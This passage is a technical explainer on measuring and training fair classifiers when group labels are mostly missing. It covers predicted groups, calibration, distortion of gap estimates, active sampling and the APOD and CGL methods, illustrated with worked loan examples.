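# Fair classifiers from partly labelled group data: predicting missing group memberships and handling the uncertainty

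## Why group labels are scarce and what a predicted group is used for

Many institutions use classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Researchers in group fairness measure whether such a model's decisions differ between demographic groups, and look for ways to shrink the difference. Most methods need to know which group each person belongs to. A lender, for example, might have 2,000 past applications but know the applicant's sex in only 200 of them. It wants to check whether its model approves women less often than men and, if so, to correct the model for everybody, including the 1,800 applicants whose sex it does not know. A common approach is to train a second model on the 200 applications, predict the sex of the remaining applicants, and use the predictions.

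Group labels are often missing. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) describes a microlender that deliberately keeps no demographic records but still wants its approval rate to be nearly independent of gender. In other cases, the law restricts collection or people decline to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, mentions respondents who see no reason to state their gender on a health questionnaire, and job applicants who withhold it because they fear discrimination in an occupation dominated by the other sex.

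A model can treat women and men differently even when sex is removed from its inputs, because other features, taken together, often reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) describe these "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The same redundancy makes it possible to predict sex when it is missing from the data.

A *group label* is the record of a person's demographic group. The lender's 200 applications with a group label form the *labelled set*, and the other 1,800 form the *unlabelled set*. "Unlabelled" means only that the group is missing, and the lender may still know whether those applicants repaid. Awasthi and colleagues call the set with group labels the first dataset, while *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) calls it the second. The *attribute classifier* predicts a person's group from their other data,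 and the result is their *predicted group*. The *task classifier* makes the decision that ought to be fair, here whether to approve a loan.

The lender can use predicted groups to measure the fairness of its task classifier or to train a fairer one, and errors have different effects in each case. To measure fairness, the lender compares approval rates across predicted groups and leaves the classifier unchanged. Some errors may cancel out, because only the gap between approval rates needs to be accurate. To train a fairer classifier, the lender feeds the predicted groups into a training procedure, and each wrong prediction changes how the procedure treats that applicant.

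### Three ways to measure a gap

Suppose the 200 labelled applicants are 100 women and 100 men, with the invented decisions below. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would repay | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Women who would default | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Men who would repay | 60 | 48 | 80% |
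| Men who would default | 40 | 6 | 15% |

Write A for the group, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and Ŷ = 1 for an approval. The *demographic parity gap* ignores repayment and compares the shares approved:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)| = |0.30 − 0.54| = 0.24

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, liken a zero gap to a stricter version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate here is 56% of the men's.

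The *equal opportunity gap* is the same difference among people who would repay:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1)| = |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20

The *equalized odds gap* also takes in the people who would default. Kenfack and colleagues define it as a sum of the difference in true positive rates (approvals among those who would repay) and the difference in false positive rates (approvals among those who would default):

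|0.60 − 0.80| + |0.10 − 0.15| = 0.25

Another convention takes the larger of the two differences, which gives 0.20, so equalized odds figures from different papers are often not comparable. The figures can be puzzling even within one paper. For one variant of their method, Kenfack and colleagues report an equal opportunity gap of 0.050 and an equalized odds gap of 0.027. The formula they print for the equalized odds gap adds a non-negative term to the equal opportunity gap, so the result cannot be the smaller of the two. Their equalized odds results must come from a different formula.

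The choice of gap matters because the same model can have a gap of zero on one of the three measures but not on another. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only the 40 women and 60 men who would repay. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps would be zero, and its demographic parity gap would be 0.20. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out this lender's decisions, and because a lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy men and an equal share of carelessly chosen women.

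Measuring fairness only on the labelled set gives imprecise estimates. With 200 people, a conventional 95% interval around the demographic parity gap of 0.24 runs from about 0.11 to 0.37. The equal opportunity gap is estimated from only the 100 who would repay, and its interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.38, so the gap could be trivial or large. The people who chose to state their sex may also differ from those who did not.

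### Training under a fairness constraint

The exponentiated gradient method of Agarwal and colleagues is widely used to close a gap between groups. The lender sets a limit, say 0.05, on how far each group's approval rate may lie from the overall rate. The first round trains an ordinary classifier. The algorithm then checks the rates (in the table the overall rate is 42%, with women 12 points below it and men 12 points above) and puts more weight on the constraints that the classifier violates. The method gets its name from these weights, which depend exponentially on the violations accumulated so far. The weights change the penalty for each decision in the training data. If a wrong decision normally carries a penalty of 1, the penalty for approving any woman might fall by 0.1 and the penalty for approving any man might rise by 0.1. A new classifier trained with these penalties approves some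 borderline women and refuses some borderline men. The rounds continue until changing either the weights or the classifier would gain no more than a small tolerance. The result is a randomized classifier, which picks one of the classifiers from the rounds at random for each decision.

The limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, so one group may be 0.05 below that rate and another 0.05 above it, a gap of 0.10 between the two. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of summary sheets on bias mitigation methods, states that in a simpler grid-search version of the method, the difference between two groups can reach twice the set bound.

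The method requires each applicant's sex during training, because the cost adjustment depends on it, but not when making a decision. Agarwal and colleagues left training without group labels as an open problem. The procedure runs the same way with predicted groups, but a woman predicted to be a man gets the adjustment meant for men, so training pushes the classifier's decision about her in the wrong direction.

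The lender, which is missing 90% of its group labels, could instead apply the constraint only to the people whose group it knows. An experiment in *FairSplit* (2026), which presents a different fairness method, suggests that this would make the constraint much less effective. The experimenters deleted group labels from training data drawn from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and used the affected photographs only to train for accuracy. Without any fairness training, the demographic parity gap was 52.8 percentage points. The method reduced it to 21.8 points when 10% of the group labels were missing, but only to 46.5 when 70% were missing.

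Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy, and an *accuracy-fairness tradeoff curve* shows by how much. Researchers train the task classifier many times under limits of varying strictness, plot each result's accuracy against its gap, and draw the curve through the results that no other result beats on both counts. One method is better than another if its curve shows higher accuracy at the same gap. On Adult, a standard set of US census records where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, Kenfack and colleagues found an accuracy of 85.1% and a demographic parity gap of 0.171 without constraints. Constraints based on the true group labels removed almost the whole gap, reducing it to 0.005, while accuracy fell to 82.9%. Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar pattern on most of their datasets, with Dutch census records as the main exception. However, a curve is only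 as reliable as the group labels used to measure the gap. Kenfack and colleagues could use true group labels for all their test records, but the lender cannot.

Some methods use no group labels. They look for the people whom the model serves worst and improve the model for them, an idea that Wang and colleagues trace to John Rawls's principle of favouring the least advantaged. This spares the lender from guessing anyone's sex, and it can protect groups that nobody thought to define. But these methods generally target errors, and error rates can be nearly equal when approval rates are far apart. In the table above, the model gets 22 of 100 women and 18 of 100 men wrong, a difference of four points, while the demographic parity gap is 24 points. Wang and colleagues also warn that the worst-served cases may be little more than scattered misclassified records. When Kenfack and colleagues ran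 three such methods on Adult, the demographic parity gap was between 0.173 and 0.200, no better than the 0.171 of the untreated model, while constraints on predicted groups reduced it to 0.009. One of the three methods did lower the average equal opportunity gap from 0.088 to 0.028, but the standard deviation over seven runs was 0.090, so this is weak evidence.

### Predicted groups as pseudo-labels

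Training an attribute classifier on 200 labelled and 1,800 unlabelled applications is *semi-supervised learning*, which means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A common technique is to let a model label the unlabelled examples and then train on those labels as if they were real. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) calls them *pseudo-labels* and explains that the technique assumes examples form dense clusters separated by sparse regions, with members of a cluster sharing a label. This is plausible for photographs of cats and lorries, but loan applications from women and men may overlap almost completely.

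Usually only some of the predictions become pseudo-labels. According to the survey *Self-Training* (2022), labelling every example at once would produce a classifier that performs just like the first one, so the standard practice is to accept the model's most confident predictions, on the assumption that mistakes gather near the boundary between classes. A wrong pseudo-label that gets through can reinforce the error that produced it, a problem known as confirmation bias. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that filtering by confidence helps with this.

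A predicted group is a pseudo-label that may help to train the attribute classifier. The lender then uses it in place of the true group to measure a gap or train the task classifier. Methods in this area also apply the confidence filter at this second step, using a *confidence threshold* to separate the predicted groups they treat as reliable from the rest. *Confidence* here means the probability that the attribute classifier gives to its own predicted group, which is never below 50% when there are two groups.

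### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

An attribute classifier can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that the features may not reveal the group. If half the applicants with a certain age, income and occupation are women, the classifier should give such an applicant a 50% chance of being a woman, and a thousand more similar applications would not change that. The second is that the classifier may have seen too few examples. If the labelled set contains only two beekeepers, both men, it gives little basis for predicting the gender of the next one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) calls uncertainty in the data *aleatoric* and uncertainty in the model *epistemic*. It borrows an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster may be "very certain that the chance of rain is 50%",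 or may estimate the chance at 20% from little data. The probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present, and neither does an attribute classifier's confidence.

As a rule of thumb, more data reduces model uncertainty but not data uncertainty, though both parts of the rule need qualifying. Data uncertainty is fixed only for a given set of features, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how adding one feature can separate two classes that had overlapped. For the lender, first name might be such a feature. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some model uncertainty remains however much data comes from the same source. Suppose all the labelled applications came through branches, and the link between occupation and sex is different among people who apply online. More branch applications might never reveal that difference, but a few labelled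 online ones could. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks, a popular measure of model uncertainty, can vanish under some training regimes while the uncertainty remains. Related measures therefore also need some care, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which compares repeated runs of one network with random units switched off.

Whatever the source of the uncertainty, the lender needs reliable probabilities. An attribute classifier has good *calibration* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the group predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, P(A = Â | confidence = p) = p for every p, where Â is the predicted group. With good calibration, a confidence threshold of 90% guarantees that at least nine in ten of the accepted predictions are correct on average, but without it there is no such guarantee.

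A model's confidence can differ greatly from its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* measures this gap by sorting predictions into bands by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands. In *CATCHFed* (2025), a study of semi-supervised learning with data spread over many devices, one earlier method had an error of 27 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence, compared with about 6 for the new method. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) lists standard corrections, such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression, that adjust a trained model's scores so that they can be treated as probabilities.

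A well-calibrated attribute classifier can still be uninformative. If half the applicants are women, a classifier that gives every applicant a 50% chance of being a woman is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the lender tell which applicants are women. Checking calibration also requires group labels that the classifier was not trained on, so the lender has to split its 200 labels between training and testing.

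## Measuring a group gap with predicted groups: the study that named the problem

Unlike the lender with 200 labelled applications, the microlender without demographic records does not know the sex of any past applicants, so it would have to borrow an attribute classifier from someone who has group labels but no repayment data. Awasthi and colleagues named this the "demographically scarce" regime, in which one party has features and group labels, another has features and outcomes, and nobody has both group labels and outcomes. They study how well the party with the outcomes can use predicted groups to estimate its task classifier's equal opportunity gap. They regard such an estimate as early evidence that could justify a more careful investigation. They also warn that misgendering people can harm them, and that a model built to guess gender for an internal audit may end up being used more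 widely.

### Why predicted groups alone cannot reveal the gap

To measure the gap reliably with any attribute classifier, an auditor needs either *joint records*, which contain both a person's outcome and their true group, or further assumptions. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants and knows only whether each has been in their job for a long or short time. Its task classifier approves everyone with long employment. The table shows two invented worlds that differ only in which applicants are men and which are women.

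| Applicants | Number | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long employment, would repay | 60 | 36 men, 24 women | 60 men |
| Long employment, would default | 40 | 24 men, 16 women | 40 women |
| Short employment, would repay | 40 | 24 men, 16 women | 40 women |
| Short employment, would default | 60 | 36 men, 24 women | 60 men |

Among applicants who would repay, the lender in world A approves 36 of 60 men and 24 of 40 women, or 60% of each group, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. In world B, it approves all 60 of these men and none of the 40 women, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. Yet the outcome data and the group data are each identical in the two worlds. In the outcome data, 60 of the 100 applicants with long employment would repay, as would 40 of the 100 with short employment. In the group data, there are 60 men and 40 women in each employment category. An attribute classifier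 trained on the group data would make the same predictions in both worlds and lead to the same estimated gap, which must be wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of them.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a more general version. For any attribute classifier and any method of training the task classifier, they construct two worlds with the same features and outcomes. Among people with a positive outcome, the group is decided by a coin toss in one world and exactly matches the task classifier's decision in the other. They state that the features and groups also match between the worlds, but they do not check this in their proof, and in some cases a labelled set would reveal the difference. The example above does not have this weakness. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for rankings. Without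 further assumptions, predicted groups are not enough to tell a perfectly fair ranking from a maximally unfair one. The separate datasets do limit the gap to a range, but Awasthi and colleagues point out that this range does not shrink to a single value as the datasets grow.

### Seven attribute classifiers on Adult

Public research datasets contain joint records, so researchers can compare an estimated gap with the true one. Awasthi and colleagues did this with the Adult census records. They first trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict income, and it was 85.79% accurate. Keeping that model fixed, they trained seven attribute classifiers to predict sex and used each one to estimate the income model's equal opportunity gap. The true gap was −0.1149, and its sign depends only on which group's rate comes first in the subtraction.

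| Attribute classifier | Accuracy | Estimated gap | Size compared with the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46% | −0.1243 | 8% too large |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.29% | −0.1450 | 26% too large |
| Support vector machine | 83.80% | −0.2045 | 78% too large |
| Logistic regression, five features | 83.43% | −0.1352 | 18% too large |
| Logistic regression, four features | 83.43% | −0.1454 | 27% too large |
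| Small neural network | 83.35% | −0.1025 | 11% too small |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.68% | −0.1200 | 4% too large |

The least accurate classifier, which used only marital status, occupation and relationship, gave the best estimate. The support vector machine was more accurate than four of the others but gave by far the worst estimate. Kenfack and colleagues conclude that neither the highest accuracy nor equal error rates affect the quality of the estimate, which is too strong a claim. The seven accuracies lie within two percentage points of each other, the experiment has only one task classifier, and an attribute classifier that made no mistakes would measure the gap exactly. The table does show that an auditor choosing between attribute classifiers of similar accuracy should not simply take the most accurate.

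An accurate attribute classifier can still give a poor estimate of the equal opportunity gap, partly because accuracy counts everybody, while the gap depends only on people with a positive outcome. The estimate also depends on which of these people the attribute classifier gets wrong. Awasthi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the most accurate attribute classifier the features allow gives the worst possible estimate. Recast as a loan example, the case has six equally common kinds of applicant, and the task classifier approves homeowners.

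| Homeowner (approved) | True sex | Would repay | Predicted sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Man | Yes | Woman |
| Yes | Man | Yes | Man |
| Yes | Woman | Yes | Man |
| No | Woman | Yes | Woman |
| Yes | Man | No | Man |
| No | Woman | No | Woman |

Two in three homeowners are men and two in three non-homeowners are women, so the best guess is that every homeowner is a man and everyone else is a woman. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves half the men and half the women, so the true gap is zero. But it approves all the predicted men and none of the predicted women, so the estimated gap is 1. The attribute classifier and the task classifier both use home ownership, so the predicted sexes match the lender's decisions exactly. Awasthi and colleagues remark that tossing a coin for each applicant's sex would work better.

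### The distortion factor

To find out what makes a good attribute classifier, Awasthi and colleagues analyse a simpler case. They assume that among people with the same true group and outcome, the attribute classifier's errors are independent of the task classifier's decisions. A creditworthy woman whom the attribute classifier labels as a man is then just as likely to get a loan as any other creditworthy woman. The assumption is plausible if the two classifiers use unrelated features, or if crowd workers supply the predicted groups and make mistakes at random.

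Consider only people who would repay, and let there be m men and w women among them. The lender approves a share α of the men and a share β of the women. The attribute classifier mislabels a share e₁ of the women and a share e₂ of the men. The predicted men then consist of m(1 − e₂) men and w·e₁ women, and the approval rate among them is

α̂ = [m(1 − e₂)α + w·e₁·β] / [m(1 − e₂) + w·e₁]

The predicted women consist of m·e₂ men and w(1 − e₁) women, so their approval rate is

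β̂ = [m·e₂·α + w(1 − e₁)β] / [m·e₂ + w(1 − e₁)]

Each rate is a mixture of α and β, and subtracting one from the other gives

α̂ − β̂ = (α − β) × (share of men among predicted men − share of men among predicted women)

The size of the second bracket is the *distortion factor*, γ. Written with the error rates, it is

γ = m·w·|1 − e₁ − e₂| / ([m(1 − e₂) + w·e₁] × [m·e₂ + w(1 − e₁)])

The estimated gap is γ times the true gap. The factor is 1 when the attribute classifier makes no errors, and 0 when its two error rates add up to 1, as they do if the classifier guesses at random. It never exceeds 1, so under the independence assumption, using predicted groups can understate the gap but cannot exaggerate it.

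When equal numbers of men and women would repay, the formula reduces to γ = |1 − e₁ − e₂| / (1 − (e₁ − e₂)²). With error rates of 0.2 for both sexes, γ is 0.6. With rates of 0 and 0.4, it is 0.6 / 0.84, or about 0.71. The table shows both cases for 100 men and 100 women who would repay, using the approval rates of 80% and 60% from the earlier loan example.

| People whom the attribute classifier mislabels | Approved among predicted men | Approved among predicted women | Estimated gap |
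|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.20 |
| 20 men and 20 women | 76 of 100 (76%) | 64 of 100 (64%) | 0.12 |
| 40 men | 48 of 60 (80%) | 92 of 140 (66%) | 0.14 |

The attribute classifier makes 40 mistakes in each of the last two rows, but the uneven mistakes distort the measured gap less. When all of them fall on men, everyone predicted to be a man is a man, and the men's approval rate is exactly right. The 40 mislabelled men make up 29% of the enlarged group of predicted women. When the mistakes fall evenly, 20% of each predicted group is mislabelled, and the two approval rates move towards each other.

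Awasthi and colleagues prove that, with equal base rates (as many men as women who would repay) and a fixed number of errors, splitting the errors as unevenly as possible between the groups always gives the least distortion. For unequal base rates, they show this only by plotting several cases. Which group has the errors also matters. If 40 women and 60 men would repay, as in the earlier loan example, and the attribute classifier makes 20 mistakes, γ is 0.58 when it mislabels a fifth of each sex. It is 0.67 when all the mistakes fall on men and 0.75 when they all fall on women, because the mislabelled women make up a smaller share of the group they are added to. The best classifier for measuring this gap therefore mislabels half of the creditworthy women. It would be a poor choice for training a fairer model. Even for measurement it has a drawback, because it leaves only 20 predicted women,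 whose approval rate is a noisy estimate.

### Why predicted groups can also exaggerate a gap

Six of the seven estimates on Adult were too large, which the distortion factor cannot explain. The independence assumption clearly failed when Awasthi and colleagues tested it on Adult. The income model and most of the attribute classifiers used nearly the same features. If a man's occupation and working hours are more common among women, the attribute classifier is more likely to predict that he is a woman, and the income model may be more likely to predict a low income.

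In the earlier example, 20 men and 20 women are mislabelled, and the true approval rates are 80% for men and 60% for women. If the lender approves 18 of the mislabelled women but only 8 of the mislabelled men, the estimated gap changes. The predicted men are 80 men, of whom 72 are approved, and 20 women, of whom 18 are approved, for a rate of 90%. The predicted women are 80 women, of whom 42 are approved, and 20 men, of whom 8 are approved, for a rate of 50%. The estimated gap is therefore 0.40, twice the true gap of 0.20. With the same error rates but independent errors, the estimate was 0.12.

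Ghazimatin and colleagues derive an exact formula for one situation of this kind, in which the true group affects a person's score only through the predicted group. This could happen if a ranking model takes the predicted group as an input. Their main measure compares how often a member of each group ranks above a member of the other. In this situation, the true gap equals the estimated gap times (1 − e₁ − e₂), so the estimate is too large. Suppose an auditor estimates a gap of 0.12 between groups of equal size, with error rates of 0.2 for both. The true gap would be 0.20 if the attribute classifier's errors were independent of the scores, and 0.072 if the true group affected the scores only through the predicted group. The auditor would need records with the true group, the predicted group and the score to test which assumption fits, and may not have them.

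Regulators face the same problem. In the US, they have enforced lending law using race predicted from surnames and addresses, notably in a series of car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) studied such predictions in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, using North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, linked to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. They prove that mislabelling mixes the groups and pulls estimated differences towards the majority group's level. But in the insurance data, the errors also varied with each ZIP code's racial composition and economic conditions, which were related to prices even after statistical controls, so predicted race could shrink or enlarge the estimated disparity.

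### Correcting the estimate with a few joint records

If the independence assumption holds, an auditor can correct the estimate with a small number of joint records. The auditor uses them to estimate the two error rates and the ratio of men to women among people with a positive outcome, calculates γ from these values, and divides the uncorrected estimate by γ.

Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers from a dataset based on the video game FIFA 20. One neural network used age and overall rating to predict whether a player's wage was above the median, and another predicted nationality from the player's name. The independence assumption is reasonable here because, among players with the same nationality and wage level, a name should have little to do with age or ability. When they checked, the violation was small. They trained both networks on 1,500 players,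 measured the true and estimated gaps on another 1,133, and kept 250 as joint records. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different random splits.

The true gap averaged 0.14, and the attribute classifier was wrong about 25% of players. The uncorrected estimate missed the true gap by 0.0831 on average. Correcting it with 250 joint records reduced the error to 0.0461, which is still about a third of the average gap. With only 100 joint records, the corrected estimate was off by 0.054. Measuring the gap directly on those 100 players gave an error of 0.0837, no better than the uncorrected estimate. The correction makes better use of the joint records because it needs them only for the error rates and the group ratio, and takes the decision rates from the much larger set of players with predicted nationalities.

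The correction also improved Ghazimatin and colleagues' estimates for rankings of the same footballers by market value and rankings of authors on the book website Goodreads by number of fans. In simulations, however, the corrected estimates became erratic as the sum of the two error rates approached 1. The correction then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any small mistake in the error rates.

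On Adult, Awasthi and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 joint records and found that the corrected estimate was more accurate than direct measurement but less accurate than the uncorrected estimate. The correction divides by a number below 1, which makes an estimate larger, and most of the estimates on Adult were already too large. An auditor who applied the correction without checking the assumption would have made the measurement worse.

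A more general correction does not need the assumption. It requires two further numbers, the attribute classifier's error rates among people who have a positive outcome and whom the task classifier also approves. In the example with the exaggerated gap, the lender approved 60 women who would repay, and the attribute classifier labelled 18 of them (30%) as men. It approved 80 such men, and the attribute classifier labelled 8 of them (10%) as women. An auditor who knows these two percentages, but not the true numbers of approved men (M) and approved women (W), can work out the numbers from the approvals in each predicted group:

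0.9M + 0.3W = 90 approved predicted men

0.1M + 0.7W = 50 approved predicted women

The solution is M = 80 and W = 60. The auditor then uses the overall error rates in the same way to find the total numbers of men and women who would repay, and so recovers the true approval rates of 80% and 60%. However, the auditor now has to estimate four error rates from joint records, two of them among approved people only.

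### Asking for group labels where the attribute classifier is least sure

Awasthi and colleagues therefore propose collecting the joint records selectively. Their *active sampling* procedure assumes that the auditor can find out a person's true group on request, for example by asking them. For the lender, it would work as follows:

1. Pick a batch of applicants who repaid, at random, and obtain their true sex. Use the answers to estimate the ratio of men to women among applicants who repay.
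2. Pick another random batch of applicants who repaid, and sort them by how close the attribute classifier's probability is to 50%.
3. Obtain the true sex of those at the top of the list, where the classifier is least sure, and add them to the labelled set.
4. Recalculate the four error rates on the labelled set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until none of the error rates changes by more than a small tolerance, then apply the general correction.

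The experiment on Adult tested a simpler use of the new labels. The researchers replaced the predicted groups of selected people with their true groups, in batches of 100, and recalculated the gap, keeping all other predictions. They compared three ways of choosing people: at random, at random among those with a positive outcome, and by the classifier's uncertainty. Over ten runs, choosing by uncertainty required far fewer labels for an accurate estimate. Measuring the gap on the sampled people alone gave much larger errors.

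These results are plausible, since a true label helps only when it changes a wrong prediction. If the attribute classifier is wrong about half of the people it is unsure of and 5% of the others, 100 labels would correct about 50 mistakes among the unsure cases and only about five among the rest. But the experiment does little to support steps 4 and 5. A labelled set chosen mainly for uncertainty contains too many difficult cases, so error rates calculated from it will be too high unless the auditor reweights the records. If the classifier is unsure about one person in ten, its overall error rate would be 9.5%, but its error rate among the people in step 3 would be 50%. The published algorithm includes no reweighting, and Awasthi and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future work.

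The procedure also relies on the attribute classifier being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If the classifier confidently labels women in a mostly male occupation as men, the auditor will rarely ask about them. The error rates may then stabilize, and the procedure will stop with most of these mistakes uncorrected.

Other studies deal with missing outcomes or model decisions instead of missing group memberships. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, consider medical data in which outcomes are scarce. They predict the missing outcomes, and in two audits this roughly halved the variance of the fairness estimates compared with using the labelled data alone. *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) assumes that the learner knows everyone's group and chooses whose outcome to request. In *Efficient Active Auditing of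 Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the auditor requests the model's decisions on people sampled from each group.

### APOD: choosing group labels while training a fairer model

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations*, collect group labels to reduce a gap, whereas Awasthi and colleagues use active sampling only to measure one. In Wang, Du and colleagues' method, Active Penalization of Discrimination (APOD), the developer knows everyone's outcome, starts with fewer than ten group labels, and adds one at a time, adjusting the task classifier after each.

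To avoid retraining a whole neural network every time, APOD divides it into two parts. The lower layers turn each record into a list of numbers that summarises it. The developer trains these layers once, without group labels, and then fixes them. Only a small set of upper layers, which turns the summary into a decision, changes from round to round. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × [(difference in true positive rates)² + (difference in false positive rates)²]

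where λ determines how much weight fairness receives. The prediction error covers all records, while the fairness penalty covers only the labelled set. Because a rate based on yes-or-no decisions does not change smoothly as the network's weights change, APOD replaces each decision in the penalty with the difference between the network's scores for "yes" and "no".

An attribute classifier, trained on the labelled set, helps APOD decide whose group to ask for next. APOD first finds the subgroup that the task classifier serves worst, by dividing the unlabelled set into four subgroups by predicted group and true outcome and calculating the task classifier's accuracy in each. It then subtracts the average of the two groups' accuracies for the same outcome, because one outcome may be harder to predict for everybody. In the earlier loan example, the lender correctly classifies 60% of creditworthy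 women and 80% of creditworthy men, so its accuracy for the women is 10 points below the average of 70%. Among people who would default, it correctly classifies 90% of women and 85% of men, so its accuracy for the men is 2.5 points below average. APOD would choose the creditworthy women, the subgroup furthest below average.

It then selects the person in that subgroup who differs most from their closest match in the labelled set. This is the record i that maximises min ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ over all labelled records j, where h is a record's numerical summary. A human annotator supplies the person's true group, and the next round begins. The rule never uses the attribute classifier's confidence, and predicted groups never enter the fairness penalty. A wrong prediction can therefore waste a request for a label, but it does not distort the task classifier's training.

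Wang, Du and colleagues support the rule with a theorem that limits how much the average loss (a measure of prediction error) can differ between the two groups. The limit tightens as the worse-served group gains labels and as fewer of its members lie far from a labelled record. The proof limits the loss of the worse-served group, which the difference cannot exceed. The theorem therefore shows that a model with small errors for both groups cannot have a large gap between them, but it doesn't show that each new label narrows the gap.

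The experiments covered six tasks on five datasets: medical survey records, two sets of credit records, Adult, and celebrity photographs. The developers' budget for group labels was between 0.4% and 3% of the training records. On Adult this was about 30 people out of roughly 7,500. Wang, Du and colleagues report the results as accuracy-fairness tradeoff curves, averaged over five runs:

- APOD performed about as well as Group DRO, a method that uses every training record's group label to reduce the loss of the worst-served group.
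- At the same accuracy, it was fairer than an earlier active learning method with the same number of labels.
- It also did better than the same training penalty with labels collected at random, which was almost the worst of the methods. Random selection copies the imbalance of the full dataset, so 30 random people from Adult may include hardly any high-earning women.
- On the medical survey, results became considerably worse when the researchers removed either the choice of subgroup or the choice of the most distant person.

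Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that a few true group labels are more useful than proxy labels for the whole dataset, because APOD outperformed a method called Learning from Failure. But Learning from Failure does not predict anyone's group. It trains a deliberately biased model of the outcome and gives more weight to the records that model gets wrong. The result therefore does not show that 30 true labels are better than groups predicted by a good attribute classifier. The study also does not test the approach of Awasthi and colleagues, which chooses people by the attribute classifier's uncertainty about their group. One alternative in the experiments instead chooses people by the task classifier's uncertainty about the outcome.

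APOD also depends on predicted groups at the end of training. Each round produces a version of the task classifier, and the developer keeps the one with the best combined score for accuracy and fairness on a validation set. That set has no group labels, so the fairness score is based on groups predicted by the attribute classifier. If errors in those predictions exaggerate the gap for some versions and hide it for others, as the errors on Adult suggest they could, the developer may keep the wrong version.

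## CGL: random group labels where the prediction is unsure

A developer who knows the groups of only a few people could skip the attribute classifier and train a model to be fair using only those people's data. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, found that such a model can be less fair than one trained without regard to fairness. They used UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs, and trained neural networks to sort people into three age ranges (under 20, 20 to 40, and over 40). The groups were four ethnicities (White, Black, Asian and Indian).

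Their main measure is a *worst-case gap*. Within each age range, they calculate the share of each group that the model classifies correctly and take the largest difference between any two groups. The worst-case gap is the largest of these differences across the age ranges. In a task with two outcomes and two groups, it equals the equalized odds gap if that gap is defined as the larger of the differences for the two outcomes.

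Ordinary training on all the photographs gave a worst-case gap of 39.0 percentage points. FairHSIC, a method that penalises statistical dependence between a network's internal features and the group labels, gave 42.0 when trained on only the 10% of photographs with group labels. The difference is smaller than FairHSIC's standard deviation of 3.7 over four runs. A second fairness method also did worse than ordinary training, at 42.5. A third did slightly better, at 36.0, but its accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training, because it used only a tenth of the data.

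Jung and colleagues therefore propose *Confidence-based Group Label assignment* (CGL), which trains on everyone. It uses the predicted group when the attribute classifier is confident and a random group otherwise.

### How CGL assigns the groups

For the lender with 200 labelled and 1,800 unlabelled applications, CGL would work as follows:

1. Split the labelled set into 160 applicants for training and 40 for validation.
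2. Train the attribute classifier on the 160.
3. On the 40, find the confidence threshold that best separates right predictions from wrong ones. The score of a threshold is the number of right predictions above it plus the number of wrong predictions at or below it.
4. Keep the predicted sex of every unlabelled applicant whose confidence is above the threshold. For the others, draw the sex at random from the shares among labelled applicants with the same outcome. If 40% of the labelled applicants who repaid are women, an uncertain applicant who repaid has a 40% chance of becoming a "woman".
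5. Train the task classifier on all 2,000 applicants, with any fairness method that needs group labels.

Suppose the 40 validation applicants give these invented results:

| Confidence | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 3 | 5 |
| 60–75% | 5 | 3 |
| 75–90% | 9 | 2 |
| 90–100% | 12 | 1 |

A threshold of 50% accepts every prediction and scores 29. Raising it to 60% rejects three right predictions and five wrong ones, for a score of 31. Raising it further to 75% rejects five more right predictions and only three more wrong ones, and the score falls back to 29, so the search chooses 60%.

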